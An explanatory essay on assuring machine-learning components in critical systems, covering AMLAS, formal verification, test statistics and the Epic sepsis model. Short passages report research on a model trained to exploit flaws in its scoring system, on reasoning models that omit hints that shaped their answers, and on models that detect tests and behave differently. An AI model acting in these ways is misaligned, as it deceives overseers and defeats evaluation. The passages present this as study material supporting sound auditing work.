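Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight to be effective, but the Act gives no figure or method for deciding how much time an overseer needs to review recommendations. A deployer could give a trained manager full authority and a button to reject any recommendation, and then send her more than she can read. A court might well decide that such oversight is not effective.

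Under Article 26, employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they put a high-risk system into use at the workplace. They would not have to consult them on its design, although national labour law may require consultation.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

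The European law's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, so it would probably cover a model that switches power lines. Air traffic is not on the list, and a planning tool like SMART might not count as a safety component anyway. FedScoop's report on the launch described SMART as meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety, while the FAA's fact sheet describes it as helping controllers keep aircraft safely apart. Under a law like the European one, whether SMART counted as a safety component could depend on which description a regulator accepted.

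The lawmakers pointed out in October that a White House memorandum for US federal agencies classes AI used in traffic control systems as "high-impact". The memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as high-impact and, if so, asked for the documents. These would let people who did not help build the tool examine why others decided to rely on it.

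## What engineers inspect before deployment

The documents that lawmakers requested about SMART would show what engineers examined before anyone relied on the tool. For conventional software, much of that record is about the code. An engineer can find the 95 percent threshold in an overload alarm's code and trace it to the requirement it came from. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) argues that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program this way, but generally cannot trace a value in a trained neural network to a requirement.

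A neural network is a model made of many simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, and often replaces a negative total with zero. The code for this is short, and much the same code could run a network that looks for debris on a runway or one that looks for tumours in a mammogram. The two networks would differ mainly in their weights. An engineer would not learn what a network detects by reading its weights, and reading 25 million of them at one per second, day and night, would take about 289 days.

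Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much either. In a conventional program, engineers have to test unusual cases to run every line. A single photograph runs almost every line of a typical image network, so full coverage doesn't show how the network handles other photographs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes tools that record which nodes respond to each image, but notes that this is not strictly analogous to traditional coverage.

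Engineers should still read the code around the model. If the model was trained on brightness values between 0 and 1 but the deployed program gives it values between 0 and 255, the model may fail completely. A careful reader can spot this mistake in the code.

### The order of an inspection

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety argument for a machine learning component while engineers develop the component. For example, engineers could apply it to a model that searches images from an airport's runway cameras for objects such as dropped bolts, luggage and animals. When the model finds one, it alerts a controller, who looks at the image and decides whether to tell an approaching aircraft to abandon its landing.

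| Step | AMLAS stage | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | 1. Safety assurance scoping | Where and when will the detector work? |
| Requirements | 2. Safety requirements | What must it find, how fast and how often? |
| Training data | 3. Data management | Do the images cover those conditions, with correct labels? |
| Model | 4. Model learning; 5. Model verification | Does it meet the requirements on new images? |
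| Larger system | 6. Model deployment | Does it still meet them once installed? |
| Operator | Mainly stages 1 and 6 | Can the controller do what the design expects? |

Engineers may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if the model fails in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more sunny images or change the requirement.

### Conditions and requirements

Engineers first inspect the conditions in which the system is meant to be used, which they call the operational design domain. Suppose the detector's designers specify daylight and a dry runway. An inspector who compares this with the airport's records may find that 30 percent of landings happen after dark, outside the detector's intended use. But she can't check for conditions that nobody has thought of, such as a new hangar whose windows reflect the evening sun onto the runway.

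*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) explains that engineers usually make verification manageable by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. A narrower domain is easier to cover with data and tests, but it leaves more cases to people. For example, if a runway detector works only in dry daylight, somebody has to search the runway at night and in the rain.

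The next step is to turn "keep the runway clear" into measurable requirements. For example, the detector might have to report at least 99% of objects 10 centimetres or larger within 10 seconds. The inspector asks where each number came from. She may learn that a 5-centimetre bolt can also damage an aircraft, or that the overall detection rate hides a serious weakness. A detector that finds 990 of 1,000 test objects meets the 99% requirement even if the ten it misses are the only animals in the test.

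Even good requirements leave out some of what people want. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between intentions and written requirements a "semantic gap". For example, a runway detector built to find solid objects may miss a fuel spill that a human controller would report without being told to. No check against the written requirements would reveal this omission.

### The training data

Hawkins and colleagues want inspectors to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Images from another airport may be less relevant because they show a different surface or camera angle. Completeness is harder to achieve because the data must cover combinations of conditions. A system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction would need data for 16,856 combinations. Few practical datasets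 contain them all, so engineers have to list the gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

Two medical cases show what such checks can find. In one, 93.6 percent of the data behind a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure came from men, although the model was meant for both sexes. In the other, a model for retinal images made 30 percent fewer errors after researchers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the specialists had agreed on together. A model can learn mistakes in the labels, and a test that uses similar labels will count those mistakes as correct answers.

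Some faults are hard to see even in carefully labelled data. Suppose the airport's staff made the training images by placing objects on a closed runway, with their yellow van parked at the edge. Because the van appears in nearly every image with an object and in none without one, the model may learn to detect the van instead of the objects. An inspector will notice this only if she thinks to compare the backgrounds of the two sets of images.

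Practitioners find it difficult to specify in advance what the data should contain. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on critical systems with learned components, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Six said that requirements for the variety or completeness of data were missing. A requirement might be that images contain a road, with no mention of what kind. One interviewee, told to collect data in varying weather, asked what that meant. Another didn't know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

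An inspector may find a dataset with no written requirement to check it against, partly because engineers often discover which data they need by training a model and seeing where it fails. Four interviewees also lacked guidelines for selecting data, and some of their teams' habits had developed without documentation. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and practice may have improved since 2023.

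### The model and its tests

Engineers then test candidate models on images kept out of training. AMLAS adds a separate set of verification images, which a different team collects to try to make the model fail. The developers never see these images. If they knew that the model had missed a black suitcase in fog, they could train it on that image, and it would then pass the test but might still miss a black rucksack in fog.

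These tests can reveal that a model has memorised its training images or fails in particular light. They will not reveal the problem with the van if the verification team also photographed its objects beside one, because the test images, though new to the model, would have the same flaw as the training images. How many images the team needs is a separate, statistical question.

### The installed system and its monitors

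A model that works on an engineer's computer may behave differently once installed. Engineers often simplify a network to fit a small computer, and Terrier asks how they can know that earlier checks still hold for the simplified version. An inspector therefore needs tests on the actual cameras and hardware, including measurements of the time from image to alert.

The larger system can also make up for a model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80 percent of video frames and decides by majority over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time. But if the runway detector missed the same 20 percent of objects in every frame because they are dark and lie on dark asphalt, the majority would still be right only 80 percent of the time. An inspector should therefore ask for results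 on whole sequences instead of a calculation from single frames.

A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks the model during use and raises an alarm or blocks its output when it detects a possible problem. It might measure the light, compare new images with the training images, or check the model's confidence. Five of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining the metrics and limits for such a monitor. One asked which score was needed to ensure a correct classification. With conventional components, engineers can often work out how a fault in one part leads to a failure elsewhere. But four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they did not know which failures the monitor should detect.

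Some of this opacity was commercial. One interviewee's team had a black box because its supplier would not reveal the details. A contract could require the supplier to disclose them, but disclosure would not make a model with 25 million weights easy to understand.

Monitors use computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they reject some correct outputs. If a detector finds 95 percent of objects and a monitor wrongly blocks 4 percent of those detections, the system finds only 91.2 percent. Another interviewee objected to moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and wanted the two to provide safety together. That seems right for the runway, because a monitor that measures only the light will not show that the detector responds to vans.

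### What the design expects of the controller

Engineers may check the rest of a system and still assume too much about its operator, as Boeing did with pilots' responses to MCAS. Suppose an aircraft is 2,100 metres from touchdown and flying at 70 metres per second, so it will land in 30 seconds. The detector takes 10 seconds to report an object. The designers allow the controller 15 seconds to look at the image and radio the pilot, which leaves five seconds for the pilot to begin the go-around. If the controller first has to finish a 10-second call with another aircraft, her instruction comes five seconds after touchdown.

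An inspector can find this fault by timing controllers in a simulator during busy periods, and should also check whether they can interpret the alert. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in British defence and security work, one of whom, a software and test engineer, said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs. An alert that reads "object, 0.83" may therefore mean less to a controller than an image with the suspected object circled. A short simulator study will not show how controllers respond to alerts after a year in which most were false.

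AMLAS tells engineers to consider the human contribution, including automation bias, when they decide what the learned component must achieve. Most of the work of checking that contribution belongs to the safety assessment of the whole system, which is outside AMLAS. In one AMLAS example, a car that detects pedestrians only in daylight returns control to the driver when the light fades, which is safe only if the driver is ready to take over.

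### A fragment of an assurance case

The results of the inspection go into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS provides patterns for such arguments, which engineers fill in for their own component. A small part of the case for the runway detector might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight on a dry runway, the detector reports at least 99 percent of objects of 10 centimetres or more within 10 seconds |
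| Context | The list of operating conditions, the camera positions and the model's version number |
| Argument | The claim holds if the test images represent those conditions, the model meets the target on them, and the installed system performs as it did in the test |
| Evidence | The data review, the independent team's test results, and timed trials with the installed cameras |
| Assumption | A controller who receives an alert can radio the pilot within 15 seconds |

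Setting the argument out this way lets a critic see where to attack it. If the yellow van is in the test images, the images do not represent normal operation, and the good test results no longer support the claim about the detector. If controllers need 25 seconds, that claim may still be true, but the runway is less safe than the designers think.

A full safety case is much longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, which produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the method, reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. This is good evidence that engineers can apply AMLAS, but not that systems built with it have fewer accidents.

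Assurance cases can also make a weak system look sound, because their writers usually want a favourable conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the case as paperwork. The Nimrod had no learned components, but the safety case for a system that has them could fail in the same way. An airport should ask someone with no stake in the detector to look for reasons the claim might be false.

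### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a given range. The best-known example is its use on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 small networks, each with about 13,000 learned parameters and 300 ReLU nodes, which replace negative totals with zero. A network used the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed to select one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

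A toy network with two nodes shows how such a proof works. Let *x* be the distance to another aircraft in kilometres, and let the network give a warning when its score is above 0.5:

score = max(0, 3 − *x*) − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The engineer wants to prove that the network warns at every distance *x* from 0 to 2 kilometres. Up to 1 kilometre, both nodes are active and the score is (3 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) = 2. From 1 to 2 kilometres, only the first node is active and the score is 3 − *x*, which is at least 1. Two short calculations are therefore enough to prove that the score is above 0.5 at all of the infinitely many distances in this range.

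Verifying a neural network is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Each node is either active or inactive, so 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limits the size of network a solver can handle. Reluplex, which its developers tried on ACAS Xu, reduces the work by postponing the choice between active and inactive. It first solves the simple linear equations while allowing some nodes' values to be inconsistent, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when it has to. According to *Reluplex* (2017), this allowed it to analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

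The developers checked ten properties. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved many of the properties for the networks they applied to. In other cases it ran out of time or found an input that broke the property. Such an input gives engineers a specific situation to examine.

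A successful proof shows that the network gives suitable advice for the stated inputs. It does not show that the sensors measure the distance correctly or that the aircraft responds in time, and it does not cover properties that nobody specified. Rounding by the computer may also make the network's results differ slightly from the mathematics in the proof.

The runway detector poses a more basic problem, because nobody can write a formula for "contains a suitcase". Engineers can instead prove that its answer for one photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof gives little assurance about rain. A raindrop on the lens changes a few pixels by more than the proof allows.

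### How far proofs reach in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved considerably since 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images. Benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, have included an image network with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the property to be verified concerned small changes to individual images. Network size alone is a poor measure of progress, because a weak property of a large network can be easier to prove than a strong property of a small one.

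*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of collision-avoidance tools, which found that no existing tool can both handle large networks and always give a definite answer. The paper's own solution avoids having to trust the network everywhere. The advice for collision avoidance originally comes from a table that is too large for current aircraft computers. A network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong, so a "safety net" stores those entries separately, and the system looks there before it uses the network.

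If a network reproduces 97 percent of a table's million entries, the safety net has to store the other 30,000. Christensen and colleagues tested simplified horizontal and vertical systems and found that networks with three to five hidden layers worked best. Together, the network and safety net gave exactly the table's advice at every point in the table. They were almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

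This strong guarantee covers only the points in the table, and two aircraft can be at a distance between two entries. An earlier version dealt with this by checking 304,000 continuous regions, though only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. The full tables for real aircraft are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. The guarantee also assumes the table's advice is good.

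The runway detector has no such table. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms, and nobody could list the correct answer for each. Safety nets therefore work very well for tasks that engineers have specified completely, but they help little when engineers used a learned model because they could not specify the task.

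Some industrial tasks fall between these extremes. Terrier reports that formal analysis established the safe operating range of a model that detects broken anchor lines on offshore platforms, and showed that the model tolerates realistic input disturbances. He directs research programmes at the French institute that develops these methods, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Explanation tools as instruments

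Engineers use explanation tools to look for faults in the model. One common tool is a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the result. If the map for the runway detector highlights the yellow van instead of the suitcase, the engineer has found a fault that the tests missed. Engineers also need to test the tool itself by checking whether it reveals faults they already know about.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model and dataset containing deliberate faults, along with a popular explanation tool. For example, they had set the age of some high earners to 38, the average. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some saw a suspicious pattern and invented a reason for it, so engineers can miss a fault even when a chart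 shows it clearly.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the tools reveal such faults at all. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they trained image models to rely on misleading cues, such as a tag on a medical scan or a blurred background. The tools worked poorly when the user did not already know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see. Some heat maps also marked a cue the model was not using. A heat map might mark the yellow van, but a slight blur across the staged photographs would give it no single place to mark.

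Newer experiments with language models have had more mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including searches of the training data, so the result is better evidence for giving inspectors full access than for any single explanation tool.

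Engineers can also read a language model's written reasoning, which is convenient but unreliable evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

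Explanation tools seem most useful for suggesting experiments, which engineers can run without trusting the explanation. Suppose a detector finds a suitcase in a photograph of a runway, and a heat map suggests that it relied on a van in the same picture. The engineer can edit out the van and run the detector again. If it no longer finds the suitcase, she has direct evidence that it relies on the van. If it still does, the map may have misled her. She can also paste the van into photographs of an empty runway and count the false alarms.

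### Where aviation standards stand

Aviation authorities are still working out how to approve components that use machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance in 2021 for AI that assists people, and extended it in March 2024 to AI that works with them as part of a team. This concept paper keeps the usual sequence of requirements, design and tests, often drawn as a V, and adds a second sequence for data and training, which turns the diagram into a W. Applicants must show that the data represent the operating conditions and that the model remains stable across them, including rare cases.

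EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency issued its first formal proposal in November 2025, took comments until March 2026 and widened the concept paper in June. Its next step is to write requirements for particular areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance.

Engineers also need an agreed way to meet such rules. A joint group from two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, has been writing a standard for this, AS6983. Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. Until it is available, companies have to agree more of the details with the authority case by case. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes summarising the evidence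 for each system in an "assurance profile" that resembles a nutrition label, similar to the one-page label clinicians received for Sepsis Watch.

A company needs more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation grades airborne software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that learned components can fit conventional procedures up to level C in a few applications. One is the system in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which the paper's subtitle calls "certifiable" rather than certified. Standard verification methods are not enough for levels A and B.

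### Can engineering and regulation carry the trust?

Passengers do not inspect an aircraft's software before they board. Terrier thinks that trust in AI for critical systems should rest on similar foundations. His case is roughly this:

1. Most people who rely on a critical system cannot check it themselves.
2. They can reasonably rely on it if engineers followed demanding standards and a regulator checked the result.
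3. Engineers and regulators can develop such standards for learned components.
4. Therefore trust in these components should rest on engineering and regulation, more than on each user's impression.

The main objection is to the third premise. Conventional methods require a specification, a way to trace each part of the design to it, and a meaningful measure of test coverage. An image model may have none of these. Five of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for learned models. One explained that the main standard for cars sets acceptable failure rates for hardware, but for software it requires following the right process.

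Terrier accepts that opacity makes most traditional methods difficult to apply, but he expects engineers to adapt them. He recalls a 1979 paper that predicted attempts to prove programs correct were bound to fail. Standards for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants now recommend such proofs. The comparison is encouraging, but the programs that engineers later verified usually had a specification to verify against, and the runway detector lacks a complete one.

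Engineers can also continue the inspection after deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the view that nobody can fully verify a complex, highly automated system at the design stage, so engineers also have to check it while it runs. But monitors are hard to specify, so this moves part of the problem without removing it. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that concluded that no single method is enough at every level of risk, and that formal proofs, monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the certification requirements.

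Regulation may also fail to make people trust a system, even where it makes the system trustworthy. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard found that some people in defence trusted equipment because their superiors told them to, while others, especially pilots, wanted to understand its limits and be able to take control. One participant who worked with underwater vehicles knew how they were programmed but still caught herself expecting them to have a dog's intuition. A certificate can't replace training each group in what the system will and will not do.

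The third premise is probably true for some learned components and not yet for others. When engineers can write down every correct answer, as in the simplified collision-avoidance systems, they can already give stronger guarantees than many conventional programs have. For an image-based detector, existing methods can find many faults but can't show that none remain. The airport can still rely less on the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without learned components reduces the evidence needed for the learned one. If radar and regular patrols already search the runway, the engineers only need to show that the cameras find enough of what radar and patrols miss to justify the cameras' false alarms.

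## How much trust test results can justify

Suppose an independent team places 300 objects on a runway, one at a time, and the detector reports every one. A detector that misses 1 object in 200 would still have a 22 percent chance of a perfect score, so the airport can't conclude that its detector never misses anything. Passing a test makes only some failure rates implausible, and the number of trials determines which.

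### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The system passes each trial with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer can then work out which failure rate would leave only a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

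*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure and may think they never will. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 trials, and it works equally well when *n* counts hours of operation.

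| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure in *n* trials raises the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. A runway detector that finds 990 of 1,000 test objects has a measured miss rate of 1 percent, but the upper bound is about 1.7 percent, so the results do not yet show that it meets a 99 percent target. The trials must also be independent, and 300 photographs of the same suitcase taken on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300.

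How much confidence a passed test justifies depends partly on what an engineer had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 detectors, of which 90 miss 1 percent of objects and 10 miss none. If passing requires 300 trials without a miss, all 10 perfect detectors pass, and so do about 4 of the others. About 3 in 10 of the detectors that pass therefore miss 1 percent of objects. The probability that a passing detector's failure rate is below the bound of 3/*n*, here 1 percent, is about 70 percent, not 95 percent.

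### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation regulators commonly require that a critical system cause less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

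They argued that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets such a requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached much the same conclusion at NASA. The argument they share can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some systems must fail less than about once in a billion hours.
2. A failure-free test supports a claim only in proportion to its length.
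3. Nobody can test for long enough before the system goes into use.
4. No other evidence available by then makes up the difference.
5. Therefore nobody can show before use that such a system is reliable enough.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how little a failure-free test shows. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 10 percent chance of lasting another year. Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough for the system Butler and Finelli considered, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies of it would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

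Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that making the average time between failures 3.7 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

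According to the argument, a system may be as reliable as required, but its engineers can't know that until it has had a great deal of operational use. Most replies dispute the claim that no other evidence can compensate for too little operational use.

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this prior information is especially valuable when no failure has occurred, and that using the upper bound on the failure rate as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions later. For example, 300 trials without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate just under 1 percent. An airport that therefore assumes the detector misses 1 percent of objects may reject a tool that is far better than its patrols. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as failure-free trials already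 completed. If experience with similar detectors counts as 20,000 trials, another 10,000 failure-free trials are enough to support a claim that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

This helps much less with extreme claims. A team that can test for 1,000 hours would need prior evidence worth almost 3 billion hours. Track records are also short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all of its *n* projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next, if nothing else is known about it. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is still 1 in 12.

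How much trust redundancy can justify depends on how often the redundant versions fail together. If three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a majority vote will be wrong at most about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Part of the reason is that inputs that are hard for one version are often hard for the others. For example, two runway detectors trained on the same photographs would probably both miss a dark object on dark asphalt. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single system when the claimed failure rate is extremely low.

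Simulation can save a lot of time where a system makes few decisions. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, a load-forecasting model needs 30,000 test forecasts, which take 50 minutes at a tenth of a second each. But five years of records contain only about 1,800 evenings, so most of the tests have to come from a simulator. If the simulator omits mass charging of electric cars, thousands of simulated evenings provide no evidence about how the model would handle it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but add that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer is right.

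The most practical response is to limit what the component may do, so that nobody has to claim extreme reliability for it. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, software at this limit would fail to shut it down about once in 100,000 years, or roughly once in a billion hours. Engineers can test the software on 30,000 realistic demands. They also have to show that demands are that rare, and add a separate safeguard if one failure in 100,000 years is still too many.

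Littlewood and Strigini later denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. The 1993 argument remains sound against claims of one failure in a billion hours based on testing alone, but many uses of AI need much less reliability. A tool that helps radiologists or forecasts the next day's load can be useful with an error rate of 1 in 100. Testing it on a few hundred or a few thousand cases can establish that rate if the cases resemble those it will meet in use.

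### Tests that do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose a runway detector misses 0.1 percent of objects in high sun and 20 percent in low sun. If low sun makes up 1 percent of the test images but 10 percent of the airport's operating hours, the test will understate how often the detector misses objects in use.

| | Share in low sun | Objects missed overall |
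|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% | 0.3% |
| Real use | 10% | 2.1% |

The detector has about a 41 percent chance of finding all 300 objects in such a test. The rule of three would then put its miss rate below 1 percent, although its miss rate in use is 2 percent. Adding more images with the same mixture would make the estimate more precise, but still for the wrong conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

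Recent language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may answer differently in a test than in use.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals is a well-known example of a gap between a developer's tests and a hospital's results. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

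The Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 stays, it would have flagged about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, missed 47, and raised about 170 false alarms.

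Neither side had necessarily miscalculated. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors need a warning before a patient deteriorates, and billing codes are a poor guide to when that happens. Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. A higher threshold would do that, but it would also lower the share of cases the model catches, which was already only a third.

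Later studies mostly supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An average over many hospitals could therefore be a poor guide to how well the model works at almost any one of them.

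Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A shadow trial at four health systems

Results like these are a strong reason to test a model at the site where it will be used before anyone there relies on it. In a shadow trial, the AI runs on live data from that site, but its output affects no decision. Engineers first fix the model's version and write down which results would be good enough. They then store each output where decision-makers cannot see it and compare it with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at GOSH, a London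 children's hospital, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the predictions, and the researchers gathered the results month by month.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger silent run. Four American health systems switched their sepsis alerts to the second version of Epic's model and left the first running in the background. The study covers 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score.

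| | Version 1 (silent) | Version 2 (live) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site. The silent run gives a good estimate of how often version 1 would have been wrong, but not of how nurses and doctors would have reacted to its scores, because nobody saw them. At the worst site, about 13 of every 14 patients version 1 flagged did not develop sepsis. To learn whether nurses would still hurry to the one who did, engineers have to show them the alerts.

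Version 2 had the opposite problem, because clinicians did see its alerts. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could prompt those orders and so help make its prediction appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely, but the comparison may still favour version 2 slightly. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

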